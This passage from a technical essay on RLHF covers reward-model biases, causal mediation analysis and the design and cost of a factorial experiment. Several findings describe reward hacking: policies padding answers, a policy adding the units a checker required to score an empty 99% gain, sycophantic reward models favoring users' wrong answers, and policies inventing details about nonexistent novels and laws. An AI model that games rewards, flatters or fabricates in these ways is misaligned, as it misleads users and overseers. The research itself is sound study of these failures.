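The quality score is about as accurate overall as the ordinary reward model, but it is more accurate on pairs where the shorter response is better and less accurate on the rest. With both PPO and a simpler algorithm, policies trained on the quality score got better ratings than policies that were trained on the ordinary reward model and wrote responses of similar length. But the intervention changed both the length bias and the distribution of errors, so we can't credit the improvement to either one alone.

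A correlation near zero over a whole batch also doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone, because the batch mixes prompts that call for short answers with prompts that call for long ones, while the policy learns from comparisons within a prompt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore checked the correlation between length and score separately for each prompt. In reward models that were already trained, they found and removed the direction in the activations that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones. On math questions, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 across five reward models, and best-of-64 accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

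This edit has side effects too. The interventions generally narrowed the score gap between good and bad responses, which would weaken the reward relative to a KL penalty. The study didn't train policies with reinforcement learning, so the size of that side effect is unknown.

This method can't isolate some biases, such as sycophancy. Even on questions that the reward models could judge correctly, they favored a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user had suggested it. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

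### Holding part of the reward model fixed

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, treat the bias as a mediator inside the reward model. A response affects its score through neurons that track quality and through neurons that track style. They looked for neurons whose activity correlates with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values $m^*$. The difference in score between two responses becomes

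$$r_\phi(x, y_1, m^*) - r_\phi(x, y_2, m^*)$$

This is a controlled direct effect of the response on the score, not a direct effect of the reward model on the policy. To see how the reward models affected policies, the team used them to label preference pairs and trained policies on those pairs with DPO. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, and one is corrected for length.

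| Source of the labels | RewardBench accuracy | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 89.0% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 89.1% | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 86.7% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 86.8% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 96.6% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 2,201 |

Fixing the neurons improved both win rates with both reward models, though one raw win rate fell slightly with another policy, Gemma-2-9B. Reduced bias was probably not the reason for the improvement. For FsfairX, the longer response won in 63.2% of labeled pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after it, and the shares for the other four features barely changed either. Unless the gains of one to two points are noise, the intervention must have changed the labels in some other way.

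*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* builds the separation into training instead. Its reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only one. An opposing network is trained to predict preferences from the other part, and training removes the information in that part that makes the prediction possible. The paper compares CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, with GoalRM, which learns by contrasting good and bad responses, and with InfoRM, which compresses its representation to discard irrelevant detail. The table shows averages on five math benchmarks outside the training distribution, over three runs.

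| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Policy's accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM produced the best policy. Its scores varied less with length than those of the other designs, but it was also the most accurate. Even in this well-repeated comparison, the better policy therefore has at least two possible explanations: the lower sensitivity to length and the higher accuracy.

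### Properties that are only measured

When no intervention isolates a property, researchers can still measure it in many reward models and relate it to the results. Treating it as a mediator then requires an assumption called sequential ignorability. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state it in two parts:

$$\{Y(t',m),\, M(t)\} \perp T \mid X, \qquad\quad Y(t',m) \perp M(t) \mid T=t,\, X$$

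The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". In the RLHF case, $T$ is the recipe for training the reward model, $M$ is the measured property, such as length bias, $Y$ is the outcome for the policy, and $X$ is everything fixed before reward model training. Assigning recipes at random guarantees the first part. The second part requires that, among reward models from the same recipe, length bias varies as if it were assigned at random.

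Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the newscasts changed students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they cared about public order. They could randomly assign the newscasts but not students' concern for public order, and a student's political views could influence both that concern and tolerance of the Klan.

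This problem is worse for reward models. Suppose cleaner preference data teaches a reward model to recognize correct content, so that it relies less on length. Recognizing content also improves the policy directly, so it is a confounder that the recipe itself affects. Even if a researcher measures and adjusts for it, the natural effects through length bias remain unidentified without a further assumption. Since all the properties develop together in one network, such confounders are probably typical.

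Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) calls it crucial, because not even randomization can enforce the second part of the assumption. In a simple linear case, the observed slope is

$$\hat b = b + g\,d$$

where $b$ is the true effect of one more unit of the property, $g$ is the effect of the hidden confounder on the outcome, and $d$ is how much the confounder rises with each unit of the property. Suppose that, in some mixed collection of reward models, each extra point of accuracy goes with 0.3 more points for the policy. Suppose also that sharing the policy's lineage is worth 5 points. Lineage would explain the whole slope if $d$ were 0.06, which means that among reward models 10 points more accurate, the share with the policy's lineage would be 60 percentage points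 higher. A reader who finds so large an imbalance unlikely can conclude that accuracy has some effect, though perhaps less than 0.3.

Another difficulty is that some properties measured during training, such as the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses, depend on what the policy has already learned from that reward model. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such feedback over time, which separates immediate from delayed effects and splits each into a direct part and a part through the mediator. The method was applied to phone messages meant to improve the mood of medical interns, partly through exercise and sleep. The delayed effects dominated, and neither immediate effect, direct or mediated, was significant. If RLHF behaves similarly, a length bias at step 100 could affect the outcome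 mostly through what the policy writes hundreds of steps later, which a single measurement before training would miss.

### Comparing policies at equal KL distance

Researchers often compare reward models using policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy. This can mislead because KL distance is itself a consequence of the reward model. If something else affects both the distance and the gold reward, selecting policies by distance can make the reward models appear to differ in their effect on gold reward when they don't.

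In this invented example, the reward model has no effect on gold reward. Reward model B gives larger scores, which adds 10 nats to the KL distance. Half of all runs have erratic updates, which add another 10 nats and lower the gold reward by 6 points.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth run | 10 nats, gold reward 60 | 20 nats, gold reward 60 |
| Erratic run | 20 nats, gold reward 54 | 30 nats, gold reward 54 |

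The average gold reward is 57 for both reward models. But comparing the policies at 20 nats means comparing A's erratic runs with B's smooth ones, so B appears to be 6 points better.

An experimenter can avoid this selection by stopping every run when it reaches a distance chosen in advance. The comparison then estimates a controlled direct effect, because the experimenter sets the distance. The problem returns only if the experimenter drops runs that never reach that distance.

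Comparing reward models at equal KL distances removes the effect of differences in the scale of their scores. By the earlier approximations for small moves, doubling the spread of the scores doubles the gain in gold reward at a fixed β but doesn't change it at a fixed KL distance, because the spread affects the gain only through the distance. Comparing at equal distances is therefore useful for finding out whether a reward model steers the policy in a good direction. But a team that plans to put a new reward model into its existing pipeline, with the same β and number of steps, needs a comparison at those settings, which includes the effect of scale. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of a larger reward model grew with distance, so a comparison at a single distance can overstate or understate that advantage.

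Comparisons at equal response length have the same weakness. *ODIN* picked the best checkpoints at lengths of about 230, 245 and 260 tokens, although reward models also change length. This was reasonable because GPT-4 and human judges may favor long answers regardless of quality. But the comparison would leave out any improvement a reward model made by getting policies to write at a better length.

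### Benchmark accuracy as a surrogate endpoint

When a team uses benchmark accuracy to choose a reward model without training a policy, it relies on what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that replaces the outcome that matters. A surrogate endpoint can improve while the outcome gets worse. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but that more patients died on them than on a placebo.

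In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. The treatment $T$ has to affect the surrogate $S$, the surrogate has to predict the outcome $Y$, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must carry no further information about the outcome:

$$P(Y\mid S,T) = P(Y\mid S)$$

Benchmark accuracy fails this test in the math experiments with CausalRM. GoalRM and InfoRM had nearly the same accuracy (82.2% and 82.5%), but the policies trained with them scored 88.5% and 49.9%, so accuracy leaves most of the difference unexplained. The test compares reward models of equal accuracy, which again conditions on a consequence of the treatment, but that is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap.

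A treatment can also improve a surrogate that generally goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. In the same experiments, the ordinary reward model was 0.8 points more accurate than GoalRM, but its policy scored 5.4 points lower.

A reward model with higher benchmark accuracy can be a worse guide during training if the recipe that raised its accuracy also changed something the benchmark ignores, such as the spread of the scores or the lineage of the reward model. The same can happen if the accuracy improved on pairs unlike those the policy will write, as ODIN's results illustrate. In ODIN's test data, people chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, which helps a reward model that scores longer responses higher. The accuracies in ODIN's table imply that the ordinary reward model is more accurate when the longer response is better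 in more than about 58% of pairs, and that the quality score is more accurate below that share. If the longer response were better in 34% of pairs, for example, the quality score would be right 58% of the time and the ordinary reward model 55%. A policy that learns to pad its answers produces more pairs in which the longer one is no better, so the quality score can become the better guide during training despite its lower benchmark accuracy.

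In both medicine and RLHF, a surrogate measure that works for one kind of treatment may fail for another. Reward model accuracy predicted results fairly well in Wen and colleagues' label-flipping experiment, but that gives little reason to trust it for choosing between two training methods, because the reward models they produce may make different kinds of errors.

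## What would an experiment that separates the causes look like, and what would it cost?

To separate the reward model's effect from the other causes, an experimenter has to vary the reward model along with the rest of the pipeline and repeat enough runs to tell effects from chance. Some studies have done part of this: Razin and colleagues crossed reward models with initial policies, and Clay and colleagues varied the base model, the reward and the prompts but not the optimizer. Two papers from late 2026, from a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, come closer.

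### Two published designs

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) paired policies built from Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with reward models built from the same two models, in all four combinations. They trained three policies per combination with RLOO and used the average of two stronger reward models as the gold reward. The two reward models used for training were equally accurate (79.8%). The table shows how much of the gain in score had no matching gain in gold reward, and how often the policy invented details when asked about novels, laws or towns that don't exist.

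| Policy | Reward model | Gain not matched by gold reward | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% |

Switching the policy from Qwen to Llama raised the unmatched share by 21.5 points on average, while switching the reward model raised it by 3.5. For invented details, the reward model made a difference of 75 points and the policy a difference of 8. How much the reward model contributes therefore depends heavily on which outcome one measures.

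It's less clear what made the two reward models so different. To make them equally accurate, the team trained the Qwen one on 3,000 pairs and the Llama one on 20,000, so lineage and the amount of data changed together. These runs also used only one reward model per lineage. The 75 points could come from lineage, from the data or from chance in training the reward models.

The experiment also found no support for the suggestion by Malik and colleagues that a reward model should share the policy's lineage. Reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but sharing a family changed the unmatched share by only 0.2 points at a KL distance of 4 nats. The 95% interval, from −10 to +10 points, does not rule out a moderate benefit.

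The other paper, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a fractional factorial design. The team retrained one reward model in eight versions to score headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower than before. They trained on pairs of responses that differed in only one of these features and shifted the target probability for each pair. A ninth version, the placebo, was trained to reproduce the original model's preferences. They then continued training each of six policies with each of the nine versions, for a total of 54 runs.

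All six policies had the same base model, and there was one reward model per version, so this design can't measure the effects of lineage or of luck in reward model training. It does show that the results can depend on when training stops. The team ranked six of the altered reward models by how far each widened the gap between the original reward model's score and the gold reward. This ranking roughly reversed between step 25 and step 200 (a rank correlation of −0.77), so a team that stopped after 30 steps would have got nearly the wrong order. The order stayed the same, however, when the team switched to reward models trained on more data or from another base.

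### A proposed design

Nobody seems to have crossed all the main components in one experiment. The proposal below does so with seven factors at two levels each, using the small models and training setup of Wang, Du and colleagues.

| Factor | One level | Other level | Changes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 80% | 70% | Reward model |
| Reward model lineage | Qwen | Llama | Reward model |
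| Score spread | 0.5 | 1 | Run |
| Policy lineage | Qwen | Llama | Run |
| Optimizer | RLOO | GRPO | Run |
| KL coefficient β | 0.005 | 0.01 | Run |
| Policy prompts | General requests | Half general, half math and coding | Run |

The design crosses all seven factors, which gives 128 combinations. Accuracy and lineage together define four recipes for a reward model. For each recipe, the experimenter trains four reward models, each with its own seed and its own random sample of 20,000 preference pairs from a common pool. Each of these 16 reward models belongs to only one recipe, so the reward models are nested in the recipes.

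The experimenter can set a reward model's accuracy by flipping some of its training labels. With 20,000 training pairs, Qwen reward models reached 86.6% accuracy and Llama ones 79.7%, so the Qwen models need more flipped labels to reach the same accuracy. This keeps the amount of data equal but makes the label noise unequal. Some difference in training is unavoidable if two unequal base models are to produce equally accurate reward models.

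Equalizing the score spread, which is the standard deviation of the reward under the initial policy, adds nothing to the experiment's cost, because the experimenter only multiplies the scores by a constant computed for each pairing of reward model and policy. Unequal spreads would confound the comparison. The altered reward models of Wang, Zhang and colleagues differed from the placebo in spread by a factor of up to 1.56. In a repeat with equal spreads, the increase in response length under the three reward models with the largest spreads fell from 134 tokens to 68, although part of that drop came from a change in the placebo runs.

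Both optimizers subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so the switch from RLOO to GRPO changes little except the division by the group's standard deviation. The levels of spread and β also form a useful pattern. Their ratio is 50, 100 or 200, and two different settings give 100. If only the ratio matters, as in the exact solution for the ideal policy, those two settings should produce equally good policies. The interaction between spread and β then equals

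$$f(100) - \frac{f(50)+f(200)}{2}$$

where $f$ is the average outcome at a given ratio. A clearly positive value would suggest that gold reward peaks in between, which two levels of β alone could not reveal.

Each run lasts 600 steps, with an evaluation every 100. Short runs would miss the effect of β. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues made formatting more valuable, policies began adding it at about the same rate whatever the β. They diverged only later, leveling off at about 7.4 extra elements per response at β = 0.0025 and 3.9 at β = 0.01.

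The design includes all four pairings of policy and reward model lineage, so it also has the conditions needed for a mediation analysis that swaps the reward model.

### One reward model, eight policies

Each reward model trains eight policies, and the four reward models from one recipe together cover all 32 combinations of the other five factors. The experimenter can choose the eight so that each level of every one of those factors appears in four of them. This is a split-plot design like the oat trial, with reward models in place of whole plots, so chance differences between reward models cancel out when comparing RLOO with GRPO, but not when comparing accurate reward models with less accurate ones.

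With $M$ reward models and $N$ runs, the variances of the estimated main effects are

$$\text{accuracy or reward model lineage: } \frac{4\sigma_R^2}{M}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{the other five factors: } \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

Suppose $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation from retraining the reward model, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation from rerunning the policy, are both 1.2 points. The table gives the smallest effect that an experiment with 128 runs would have an 80% chance of detecting.

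| Effect | Reward models | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or reward model lineage | 4 | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| Accuracy or reward model lineage | 16 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy or reward model lineage | 32 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| Any of the other five factors | Any of these | 0.21 | 0.6 |

With one reward model per recipe, the true standard error would be 1.22, but treating the 128 runs as independent would give 0.21. Doubling the number of runs would lower the true standard error only to 1.21. Training 32 reward models would add little to the cost, but each would then serve only four policies, and two of the ten two-factor interactions among the run-level factors could not be separated from differences between reward models.

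The interaction between reward model lineage and policy lineage is easier to measure than the main effect of reward model lineage. Every reward model trains policies of both lineages, so chance differences between reward models also cancel here, as long as they affect both lineages about equally. The RewardBench 2 experiments needed this comparison but didn't include it.

No published study seems to give $\sigma_R$ for RLHF, so the 1.2 is a guess. There is some evidence from elsewhere that random variation before the final training stage matters. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three draws of training data with eight training seeds in each of three settings. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the data draw and from variation that neither the draw nor the seed explained.

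### How many runs?

For the run-level factors, a main effect has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt N$, and an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of detection. The number of runs needed to detect an effect $\Delta$ is therefore

$$N \approx \left(\frac{5.6\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

A reasonable first guess for σ is 0.8 points, which *SD-Search* (2026) found over five seeds for 3-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search tool. With this σ, 16 runs can detect an effect of 1.1 points. Detecting an effect of 0.38 points, the estimated benefit of a 70B reward model in Ivison and colleagues' eight cells, would take about 140 runs.

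RLHF results appear to be noisier when the outcome is a judge's win rate. Wang, Du and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.3 to 3.3 points for nine training conditions with two or three seeds each. Pooling them gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.9. With that much noise, an experiment could detect an effect of 1.7 points with 16 runs, 0.6 points with 128 runs, and 0.38 points with about 310 runs.

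In the same experiments, policies trained with the reward model beat the initial policy in 66.6% of comparisons, and policies trained directly on the gold reward did so in 75.7%. That 9.1-point gap indicates how large the reward model's effect could be. The proposed design could detect an effect of 1.8 points, about a fifth of the gap.

The σ in the formula has to be the spread between independent runs, as Verma stresses, not the uncertainty from the finite number of test prompts. That uncertainty can be small even when the runs disagree. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models for accuracy and three for faithful reasoning, and measured how far each model's behavior depended on its stated reasons. Every run's result was statistically significant by itself, but the three accuracy runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the sign changed with the seed.

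*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating σ from a pilot of perhaps ten seeds. That helps, but with ten seeds the true σ could be between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. The required number of runs depends on σ squared, so it could be from about half to three times the planned number.

### Start with 16 runs

Some screening is possible without any reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues forecast how a change of reward model would alter some feature $f$ of the responses, such as their length, from

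$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(f(x,y),\; r_{\text{new}}(x,y)-r_{\text{old}}(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the change in the feature's average and κ is a constant that depends on the amount of training. The calculation needs about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and their scores from both reward models. It predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast had the same sign at every starting policy, and it explained 82% of the variation in the size of the response. It explained 66% for replacements by ordinary reward models, with κ fixed beforehand. An experimenter could use it to check whether the chosen levels differ enough to matter.

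The experimenter can then start the policy runs with 16 of the 128 combinations, one for each reward model, chosen so that no main effect is aliased with another main effect or a two-factor interaction. These runs count toward the total, so the screening adds no runs unless it leads the experimenter to change the levels.

Its main use is to find settings that collapse and to estimate σ roughly. It shouldn't be used to decide which factors to drop, because with one run per reward model, every main effect has a standard error of 0.85 points. A real effect of 1 point would reach significance only about 22% of the time.

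### Controls, outcomes and rules

Another 16 runs, with scores shuffled among the responses to each prompt, measure the placebo effect. They cover the eight combinations of policy lineage, optimizer and prompts, with two seeds each. This is enough to estimate the average effect roughly, but not the effect in any one combination. Mao and colleagues used 16 to 32 seeds per condition in their main comparisons of random rewards, and a few runs still produced much of the gain.

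The main outcome is each policy's win rate against one fixed set of reference responses, according to a judge unrelated to the policies, the reward models and the gold reward. Comparing each policy with its own starting point instead would remove part of the effect of policy lineage. Because the two reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* differed so much on invented details, the experimenter should also test for such behaviors specifically.

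Seven factors have 7 main effects and 21 two-factor interactions. If none were real, about 1.4 of the 28 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The experimenter should therefore name a few primary effects before the first run, such as accuracy and the interaction between the two lineages, and treat the rest as exploratory.

Rules for failed runs need the same treatment. In the fractional factorial experiment, two of the eight altered reward models made responses so long that 48% and 30% of them reached the length limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues excluded these two from the main analysis under a rule fixed in advance. Including them hardly affected their main forecast but cut the share explained by a rival forecast from 50% to 15%. The proposed experiment should instead keep collapsed runs in the main analysis and count their low scores.

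### What it would cost

The 12 runs that crossed policy and reward model lineages took 362 A100 GPU-hours, or about 30 for each 600-step run. Reward models of this size took less than one hour each to train.

| Item | Number | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy runs | 128 | 3,860 |
| Runs with shuffled scores | 16 | 480 |
| Reward models | 16 | 14 |
| Allowance for failed and discarded runs | 17% | 740 |
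| Total | | about 5,100 |

The allowance is the overhead that Wang, Zhang and colleagues report for their project. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about $10,000. The 144 policy runs would take about a month and a half on one machine with four GPUs. A university group could afford this, but only because the models have 1 to 2 billion parameters.

### Would the results hold for larger models?

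A small experiment can miss problems that a reward causes at full scale. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tested a reward for setting up problems correctly. At one twelfth of full scale, every trend was flat. At full scale, the policy learned to add the units that the answer checker required, which produced an apparent gain of 99% but no real improvement.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that methods that look better with little computation can be worse with a lot. But they also found a way to anticipate this. They fit the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of computation $C$ with

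$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computation needed for half the gain and $B$ the steepness. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. Some choices raised the ceiling, such as more precise arithmetic in the last layer (from 0.52 to 0.61). Others, including how to normalize rewards, mostly changed the speed.

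Results from smaller models may also carry over to larger ones. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that a power law could predict how efficiently larger models learn mathematics. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three ways of filtering coding problems ranked in the same order with 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on every seed. The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.5 points for the larger model, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for the smaller one, so larger models may need fewer runs.

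These replies are only partial. The studies rewarded correct math answers or working code, and none varied a learned reward model. The curve used by Khatri and colleagues can only rise and level off, but gold reward often falls again when a policy is trained on a learned reward model. A curve fitted to the training reward would also have looked excellent for the policy that learned to add units.

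It would be better to repeat a few important cells with a larger model. Khatri and colleagues ran their first round of ablations at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, on newer chips. At that rate, two runs for each of the four lineage pairings would take about 30,000 GPU-hours. All 128 combinations would take at least 450,000, more than the roughly 400,000 used in their whole study. If the small experiment and the eight large runs agree on the sign and rough size of the lineage effects, that gives some reason to trust the small experiment on the other factors. If they disagree, its results apply only to small models.

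### Gold rewards without human errors

An experiment with a synthetic gold reward may also miss mistakes that people make. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the two gold reward models agreed with each other on 91% of test pairs, and judge models from two unrelated families agreed with their average on 85% to 87%. This agreement makes an error specific to one model family unlikely, but all these models could miss the same things.

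The synthetic labels differ from human ones in at least one important way, which is how much they favor length. The gold reward favored the shorter response in 55.6% of the preference pairs, whereas people chose the longer one in 66% of ODIN's test pairs. The two datasets contain different responses, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. But a reward model trained on the synthetic labels probably learns less of a preference for length than one trained on human labels, and the experiment would then understate how much damage that preference does. Randomly flipping labels doesn't restore the preference, but the method of shifting target probabilities could, by adding a known preference for length as an eighth factor.

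People could also check the outcome, though this would be expensive. Comparing 100 responses from each of the 128 policies with the reference responses would take 12,800 votes, about as many as the Chatbot Arena experiment collected for its ten models. Voting noise alone would give each main effect a standard error of about 0.9 points, so only run-level effects of 2.5 points or more would be reliably detectable. Measuring smaller effects would require the automated judge.

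### Chosen levels and shares of variance

The most basic limit is that the shares of variance depend on the levels chosen. A wider gap between the two accuracy levels would probably give accuracy a larger share, as with the shares calculated from the GSM8K scores.

Random sampling of levels would solve this in principle, but there is no agreed population of base models or prompt sets to sample from. It also takes many samples. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* used five reward functions and five seeds, and its intervals were very wide. In the proposed design, only the seeds and data samples are drawn at random, so it can estimate variance in a wider population only for those two sources. Results for the seven factors should be given as the effect, in points, of changing from one named level to another, such as "from 80% to 70% accuracy, with these two base models".
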